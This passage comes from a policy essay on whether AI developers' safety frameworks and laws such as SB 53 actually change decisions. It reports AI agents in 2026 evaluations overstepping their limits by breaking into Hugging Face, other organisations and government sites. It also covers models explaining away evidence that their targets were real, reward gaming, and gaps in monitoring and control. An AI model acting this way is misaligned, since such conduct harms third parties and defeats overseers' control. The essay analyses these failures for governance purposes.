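The Codex dispute also shows the main difficulty with penalising companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves, which is that they can write vaguer promises to avoid penalties. OpenAI could defend itself because its clause had more than one possible reading.

Suppose two developers each write a clause about models with dangerous hacking abilities. (Both clauses are invented.)

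- **Developer A:** "Before employees use such a model, outside testers will make 500 attempts to get it past our monitor. We will not proceed unless the monitor catches at least 475."
- **Developer B:** "We will apply appropriate safeguards before significant internal use of such a model."

Developer A runs the tests and its monitor catches 460 attempts, or 92%. A manager lets employees use the model anyway. The Attorney General needs only the test record and the date of first use to prove a breach. Developer B runs no tests at all, but says its passwords and activity logs were appropriate and the internal use wasn't significant. The state would have to persuade a court otherwise. Developer A could pay up to $1 million and Developer B nothing, although A did more to make its model safe and knows more about its weaknesses.

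Developer A's lawyers can estimate what the precise clause will cost. If the company introduces six models a year, has a 10% chance of missing its target each time, and goes ahead even when it misses, it should expect 0.6 breaches a year. If the state catches every breach, the expected penalties would be at most $600,000 a year. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily afford that, though it might worry more about headlines and other lawsuits.

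Larger fines would make the problem worse. With a maximum of $75 million, the precise clause could cost Developer A up to $45 million a year, and its lawyers would have a much stronger reason to copy Developer B. A higher fine gives companies more reason to keep the promises they still make, but it also discourages them from making any they can avoid.

A company can also put its legal duties and its voluntary goals in separate documents. OpenAI published its framework for regulators three months after the Codex dispute and kept the older Preparedness Framework in force. There are ordinary reasons to do this, such as having to satisfy several laws at once, but it raises the question of which document the company has to follow. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the state could argue that the older document counts too.

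### What minimum rules and audits can do

Lawmakers can limit this effect by requiring a plan to cover certain topics. California, for example, requires ten, including internal use, so a company can't leave that out altogether. But the requirement does little about Developer B, which has described an approach, even though it is a poor one.

The EU has a stronger remedy. Its Code asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and Developer B's clause does neither. More importantly, the Act requires a developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks even if it promises nothing, so a developer with a vague framework has the same duty and a weaker case that it has complied. But the Act's requirements include words such as "adequate", so the Commission and the courts still have to decide how much protection is enough.

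Audits help in a different way. An auditor in Illinois might conclude that Developer B had followed its framework, because a promise to do what is appropriate is hard to break. But the auditor also has to look for material gaps, and could report that the company had no standard for judging its safeguards. If the published summary included that finding, customers and legislators would learn that the promise meant very little. If auditors only compared records with the company's own wording, Developer A would get the worse report, and the audits would add to the incentive to be vague.

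The duty to justify changes also helps. If Developer A replaced its clause with Developer B's, it would have to publish the new version and explain the change. The duty protects existing promises better than future ones, because a company that starts with a vague framework has no precise clause to withdraw.

### Whether the rules come too early

More detailed rules would reduce vagueness, but they could also force companies to keep using methods that turn out to be poor. If California had required Developer A's 500 attempts in 2026, a model that had learned to recognise tests might pass all 500 by 2028. The company would still have to pay for the test, and might have fewer specialists available to develop a better one. Karnofsky's account of bad rules inside companies applies even more to a statute, which is much harder to change.

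This is a good objection to putting test methods in legislation, but it is much weaker against SB 53, which leaves the methods to developers. The computing threshold is the part of SB 53 most likely to become outdated, since a more efficient developer might build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The law partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

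Lawmakers face a tradeoff between leaving room for vague promises and risking outdated rules. They can ease it by putting the duty to control severe risks in a statute and leaving the methods to a document that specialists can revise. The EU does this with the Act and its Code, and New York could do something similar through its new office.

### The prospect of a federal law

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. A developer can test its own models without a law, so it benefits from one mainly because its rivals have to test theirs too, as in the example of the two developers. OpenAI could also benefit if one national law replaced several state laws, particularly if the national law were weaker. Its general support for legislation is therefore weak evidence of which duties it would accept.

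Federal attempts to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws have not yet produced a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps: a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court, a White House legislative framework in March, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to cancel state laws. An act of Congress could still replace SB 53, which yields to federal law where the two conflict.

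The nearest thing to a replacement is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

An earlier draft from the same two legislators went further than any of the state laws. It called for audits by licensed auditors every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June. Under that rule, a 90-day breach could cost $90 million, enough to change the decision in the example if the authorities were almost certain to discover the breach.

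As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, making the federal rules a minimum. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

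Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of such a minimum. But they will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds they would need to override a presidential veto on their own.

The argument about immature methods also applies to pre-emption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December debate in which the industry representative Matt Schruers asked for one consistent national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to stop states from making their own rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". If Congress chose a poor standard, states would have to wait for Congress to fix it, whereas under Trahan's version they could add a missing safeguard themselves.

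## Whether the process has changed decisions

The best evidence on developers' plans comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and paused parts of their training. Their models also broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests that year.

If voluntary plans work, we would expect companies to hold models back without being legally required to, and to correct their plans when something goes wrong. If the plans are mainly documents, we would expect companies to have identified the right risks in writing and carried on regardless. If only a law can make a company keep a promise that goes against its interests, we would expect companies to hold models back mainly when they lose little by doing so or when they fear the authorities.

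The same four questions are useful for each case: whether the company had written the risk down beforehand, whether a rule set in advance triggered the action, who decided, and what the company gave up. The question about rules matters most for judging a plan, because a company with no plan might also stop after an accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in July when about 700 of its AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI uses these tests in its safety process to judge how dangerous a model is, and it had left out some safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

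OpenAI had already recorded the general risk in its framework for regulators, published in May. The company said there that it estimated the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks and loss of control.

OpenAI's staff also had more specific warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

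The agents got out again the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own models until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It stopped the evaluation that day and had stopped all training and use of the main model responsible by 25 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had built a message board, or how much it mattered, although other people in the company knew about it. A risk register with a named owner should prevent this gap, because the owner would have received all three warnings. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests these were unclear in June.

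OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the agents' reasoning in much of its training, but not in these evaluations. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the attack, so this estimate benefits from hindsight.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. It soon reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

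In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which it had missed since January. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of 481 million found no others as serious. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier system cards. Its models had sometimes interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had sometimes pursued tasks recklessly. But Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal that the problem was this severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

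Staff at OpenAI saw a warning and let the test continue, whereas nobody at Anthropic seems to have known there was a decision to make. A stricter rule for stopping a run might have helped OpenAI, but it would not have helped Anthropic unless someone had been watching the runs.

Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described their targets as simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also disregarded strong evidence that the targets were real. The revision matters in practice because a better checklist can fix a configuration mistake but not a model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

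### The Critical rating for Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level, which requires safeguards even during development. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, whereas its rule for other advanced models covered only training and evaluations.

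This is the clearest case of a written rule changing what a company did. OpenAI acted within a day, before it had proof that the model was Critical. The rule doesn't account for the whole response, because the Hugging Face attack had already led OpenAI to pause some of Astra's training. But OpenAI dates the extra monitoring to its finding about Astra, and that monitoring is hard to explain without the framework.

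On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework sets no pass mark for such tests, so OpenAI judged for itself whether this was enough.

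The rule may also have taken effect too late. One expert told Fortune in July that, on a plain reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face had already met the Critical standard. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. It wrote in its technical report that the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the threshold. The threshold may not have been met, however, because hundreds of agents had worked together, and one part of it requires a model to find flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems.

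OpenAI must apply stronger safeguards once it rates a model as Critical. But it has to test the model to decide on that rating, so the tests can take place before the safeguards are required, and in July the tests themselves caused the harm.

### The August pause

OpenAI took its most expensive known steps that summer even though no rule clearly required them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

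OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But it had stopped many research tasks immediately after the attack, and it gave both the attack and the early results for Astra as reasons for slowing down. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

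Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. This is a statement of intent that doesn't specify when OpenAI must pause, for how long, or who can end the pause.

OpenAI has not said how much the delay cost, though it refers to "great cost". If a major model appears about every 110 days, a two-week delay is roughly an eighth of the time between releases. Outside experts estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring will add ongoing computing costs.

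### The September pause and the shelved model

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the 20 September incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. In both accounts, OpenAI paused training because of an incident, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

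OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met that condition, because the condition depends on the company's own confidence.

Three days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This may be the best example of a test stopping a product before an accident happened. At the start of the month, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope, so the concern was not new. But it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard that OpenAI had set in advance, or who decided to shelve it.

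OpenAI also learned in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed, and reported it in September. If that was the first the Australian authorities heard of it, they lost several weeks in which they could have checked their systems.

### Anthropic's halts

After its own breaches, Anthropic stopped outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are the sets of tasks and tools in which a model trains. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training. Anthropic says these halts were a response to the incidents and cites no rule requiring them.

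Two earlier decisions are better evidence that routine checks can change a developer's plans. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic did all this before it knew of any of the breaches.

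Staff found a problem and acted on it, so these decisions don't show that a published policy made the difference. But staff had evidence to act on because Anthropic had been building tools to look for this kind of behaviour since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had noticed that model's tendency to game its rewards only late in training.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Was the risk written down? | Did an advance rule trigger action? | Who decided? | Cost |
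|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held back** | | | | |
| Astra's rating and restricted release | Yes, as a capability threshold | Yes | OpenAI's leadership, under its framework | Some weeks of delay and limited access |
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes, in general terms | Not clearly | OpenAI; no named person | Two weeks of training, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, after July | No known rule | OpenAI; no named person | Unknown |
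| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes; OpenAI already tested for it | Unclear | Unclear | A planned release |
| Anthropic's halts | Partly, in system cards | No rule cited | Anthropic; no named person | Several weeks for some training |
| **Failed to prevent harm** | | | | |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, in general terms, and staff had seen signs | No | On-call staff let the test continue | A break-in, and $4–15 million in computing to investigate |
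| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | Milder forms only | No | Nobody noticed in time | Break-ins at several organisations |
| Australian Medicare portal | Yes, as loss of control in general | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the response to Astra's rating clearly followed a rule the company had written in advance. The two OpenAI pauses and Anthropic's halts were improvised after incidents. A source similarly told Axios that the Hugging Face attack started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

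This counts against the view that the plans were adequate as they stood. It also counts against the claim that they are only paperwork, because the Astra rule changed how OpenAI worked, and having monitors already in place helped OpenAI extend its monitoring within weeks.

The case for legislation also gets mixed support. Both companies paused even though no known statute required them to, but legal pressure was growing at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. California later sued. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies acted from fear of lawsuits and how much from concern about the danger.

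When companies improvise, each also decides for itself whether to pause. In the same month that OpenAI paused training, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both may have been right about their own models, but there was no shared rule for judging their decisions.

### What outsiders can't find out

The known cases are a biased sample. They include decisions that a company chose to announce and accidents that were too large or public to hide. If a company quietly delays a model because of a safety test, the delay looks to outsiders like an ordinary schedule change. The plans may therefore have prevented harm in cases that were never made public.

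Anthropic, for instance, has disclosed a "Model 2" that it does not plan to release. The reason could be safety, but the model could also be too expensive or useful only for research. In November, Business Standard relayed reports that staff at both companies doubted whether some unreleased models could be released safely, but that doesn't show what management will do.

It is just as hard for outsiders to see when a company records a risk and then ignores it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of it from the company's risk report in August. This counts in favour of such reports, because an outsider would probably never have found the gap. But readers can't tell how many similar gaps a company has left out of its report, or whether anyone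 knew about this one and let it continue.

Outside investigators have not filled this gap for OpenAI. The company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. That is reassuring about the account of how the agents behaved, but the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue fell outside the period the investigators studied.

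The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries that go further. Anthropic has agreed to an inquiry closer to what METR wants. METR will investigate Anthropic's four breaches for at least eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

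### Whether learning from incidents is enough

Defenders can reply that this is how the process should work. Karnofsky argued for plans that companies improve as they use them, and both companies have changed a great deal since July. OpenAI left the agents running for a week after the alarm in June, until they caused an outage, but it stopped the work two and a half hours after the alarm on 20 September.

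That is a big improvement, though it may still fall short of OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI introduced a rule in August that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert was one of these, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

The models also seem to have improved. In a test OpenAI built from the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In Anthropic's replication of its own worst breach, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still misbehaved about 30% of the time. A model that does well on a test built from the last incident may also fail in a different situation.

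The harder objection is that both companies had named some of these hazards before July. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal of ensuring that its models do not cause harm autonomously. OpenAI had its own list of risks and its staff's reports from May. Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* recounts that OpenAI had also suspended internal access to a long-running model that was told to use only Slack but posted its results on a public website.

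Some of what happened in July was new. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation, and a company can't be blamed much for failing to predict how hundreds of agents would divide up the work. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was also surprised. She called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get", which is a reason for developers not to rely on accidents to learn what can go wrong.

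The defence is much weaker for precautions that both companies already understood. OpenAI had monitors but didn't run them on its most dangerous tests. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every cyber evaluation that the test environment is sealed off from the internet, a check it could have thought of without a break-in.

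## Whether commitments last when they become costly

OpenAI and Anthropic improvised most of their pauses in 2026. Anthropic had promised in writing to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but it withdrew the promise that February. A company that can rewrite its own policy may drop a promise before anyone finds out whether it would have kept it. Readers can still compare the old and new texts to see what changed and how close the company was to having to act on the promise.

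### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

From 2023 until version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was committed to pausing developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, as Williams and Freund describe. In its change log, Anthropic called this its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

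Anthropic's promise was always partly conditional. A footnote in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

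Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made competitors' behaviour central. Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

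| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such a model can make that argument | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic's protections match or exceed theirs |
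| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | Pause, or lower the required safeguards and acknowledge the risk | No duty to delay |

If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

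In the first situation, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It can therefore go ahead before any rival has released a comparable model, and even if it doesn't know how far behind its rivals are. Some press coverage made the change sound smaller than it was. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

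Anthropic may never have such evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The second situation is probably just as rare, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the duty.

Anthropic justified the change by citing the danger of pausing alone, but it also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose, because it expected the disadvantages of keeping it to become too great.

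Anthropic kept the parts of its old standard that it could already meet. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists four dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to all developers for two of them, help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and opportunities for AI sabotage. It doesn't predict this for the other two, novel weapons and automated research, which would probably require much stronger protection against the theft of model weights.

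### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI research. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment covers a single model while the statement to investors is about where the company's research is going.

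Outsiders thought Anthropic might have been late to reach this conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but they found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

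The old and new thresholds are worded differently, so nobody can say exactly what version 2.2 would have required in November. That version might well have forced Anthropic to adopt much stronger safeguards or pause. As worded, version 3.0 requires a delay in response to the finding only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful.

Anthropic loosened the rule about nine months before it would have become burdensome, as someone who distrusts voluntary plans would have predicted. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic did so to avoid the burden. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, and Anthropic did put off pre-training its next model in November, although its policy doesn't seem to have required the delay.

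Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. WPXI reports that the law he proposes would include "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety has not improved to match.

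The law Anthropic is asking for is close to the promise it dropped in February, except that it would apply to every developer. This makes the company's explanation more believable, because a company that simply disliked being stopped would have little reason to ask for a law that could stop it.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promise, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that the company has made future trust harder. This is a problem for Anthropic's own plans, because it wants developers to accept common safety standards. Until a law exists, each developer would have to believe that the others will keep to an agreement even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

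In a second post on thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that a model doesn't have to pass any fixed check before release. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also judges whether the argument is good. He also worries that the company no longer has to maintain the practical ability to pause. A company that has promised new models to customers and reserved computing power for its next training run may find it very hard to stop, even if its leaders want to.

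Mowshowitz overstates the case a little. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, and the two duties to delay are commitments, though narrow ones. But the policy gives the officer no fixed standard to apply, so a great deal depends on who holds the job.

Anthropic can correctly reply that its policy always allowed for revision and included an exception for reckless rivals. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back. People who relied on the promise would reasonably have expected it to last until then, or at least until a rival had behaved recklessly.

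### What Anthropic has amended since

In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Any company has that freedom without writing it down, so the clarification doesn't replace anything Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic also clarified that the threshold for AI research means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just researchers' productivity. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers, so a company would probably double productivity first.

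Version 3.2, also from April, strengthened the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers. Version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about them. Requiring approval makes it harder for management to pick a reviewer who is likely to be lenient.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic doesn't explain in its short summary whether this made the threshold easier or harder to reach, so readers have to work it out from the marked-up text.

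### Revisions that are harder to see

Anthropic's February rewrite was at least easy to notice. Stelling and colleagues examined revised frameworks from across the industry and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They write that unless a company publishes a change log with its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. They suggest that companies state their risk tolerance explicitly, to give readers a fixed standard for comparing later versions.

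Small edits can also weaken a commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, which it uses for models that might help people make biological weapons. The standard already excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. The amendment also excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders with no government behind them. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

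Anthropic may have been right that defending against such insiders was unrealistic at the time. But the company narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, when readers have the most reason to ask for evidence.

Comparing versions also reveals nothing where the original wording was loose. For example, METR quotes xAI on the thresholds and procedures it "may utilize".

### Promises that grew stronger

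OpenAI has instead expanded its safeguards since July 2026. Its April 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI has since introduced isolation and stage reviews that apply whether or not a model is Critical. It also wants safety cases and evidence about a model's alignment during training.

These measures take computing power and researchers' time. OpenAI adopted them after its agents had attacked another company, when doing nothing would also have hurt OpenAI. They therefore show that a company can promise more under pressure, but not that it will keep those promises once the pressure eases. OpenAI has announced most of the measures in posts and guidelines, and it could drop a practice described in a post more quietly than a rule in its framework.

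Anthropic has also added some restrictions. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Eadicicco. The delay gives staff time to find problems before the model can influence its successors. Going two weeks without its best model is a real disadvantage for Anthropic, because its models do a growing share of its research.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

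OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that type and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

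The clause and the April 2025 framework that contains it still seem to be in force, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. Anthropic's old footnote disappeared with version 2.2, but the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Under its current clause, OpenAI may relax a fixed requirement because of a rival. Anthropic's current clause contains no general requirement to delay, and whether one begins to apply depends on its rivals' position. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

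In a hypothetical example, three developers have safeguards at levels 9, 7 and 5, where 10 is the strongest. Under one rule, each may lower its safeguards to match the weakest. Under the other, a developer that lowers its safeguards must stay at least one level above the weakest, which is roughly what OpenAI's clause requires.

| Developer | Starting level | Lowest level if each may match the weakest | Lowest level if each must stay above the weakest |
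|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the matching rule, all three can end up at level 5 without anyone breaking a promise or C changing anything. OpenAI's condition helps only a little, because A can still fall from 9 to 6. If a fourth developer then enters the market at level 2, A and B can fall to 3. How far each company can fall depends on the least careful one, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

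Defenders of these clauses argue that one developer's restraint does little to reduce risk if others go ahead. Whether they are right depends on how the harm would happen. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% for a model with level 9 safeguards, 0.5% at level 7 and 2% at level 5.

A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will choose the model with the weakest protections. The risk is then about 2% a year because of C, whether A stays at 9 or drops to 5. The defence works well in this case if the models are equally capable and equally easy to get. It is much weaker if only A's model is good enough to help him.

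If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each company adds its own risk. Assuming these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2.6% a year at the starting levels. It rises to 4.4% if A alone drops to level 5, and to 5.9% if B follows. A's restraint prevents a large part of the total risk even though C remains careless.

The attack on Hugging Face was this second kind of danger, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during the company's own tests. A competitor's weak safeguards would not have justified weakening the barriers around those tests. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out if the company applies it honestly, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

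Anthropic's concern that it could lose its ability to do safety research is a separate argument. It could hold even when a developer's restraint directly prevents some accidents, but it is very hard to test, and any company could use it to justify almost any release.

### Which promises have lasted

Promises to report and review have lasted best so far. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including both thresholds the company had moved. Anthropic also keeps an archive of completed roadmap goals in their original wording, so readers can check whether it met the goal it had set or an easier one.

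Unconditional promises to pause have held up worst. Anthropic withdrew the best-known one before having to act on it, and OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival is careless. Pausing is a bigger sacrifice than reporting, which probably explains much of this. A risk report takes staff time and may be embarrassing, whereas Amodei considers even a six-week delay "substantial" because competitors are so close.

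OpenAI did keep its rule for Critical models when following it became burdensome. To apply the rule to Astra, the company had to restrict its own staff's work and build new safeguards. But the rule required protections and set no minimum delay, so OpenAI could follow it and still begin releasing the model within a month.

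## What holds a developer to its plan where no specific statute applies

OpenAI kept its rule for Critical models although no known statute forced it to. Many other promises fall outside the new AI laws. SB 53, for example, penalises only large developers and covers only certain catastrophes. A company might still keep such a promise because it made a pledge to a government, because general law punishes deception, or because its directors, staff or customers insist.

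### Pledges to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

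Some of the wording was ambiguous. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments soon covered every important new model. If it meant the day of each release, they covered a new model only if it was more powerful than every existing one.

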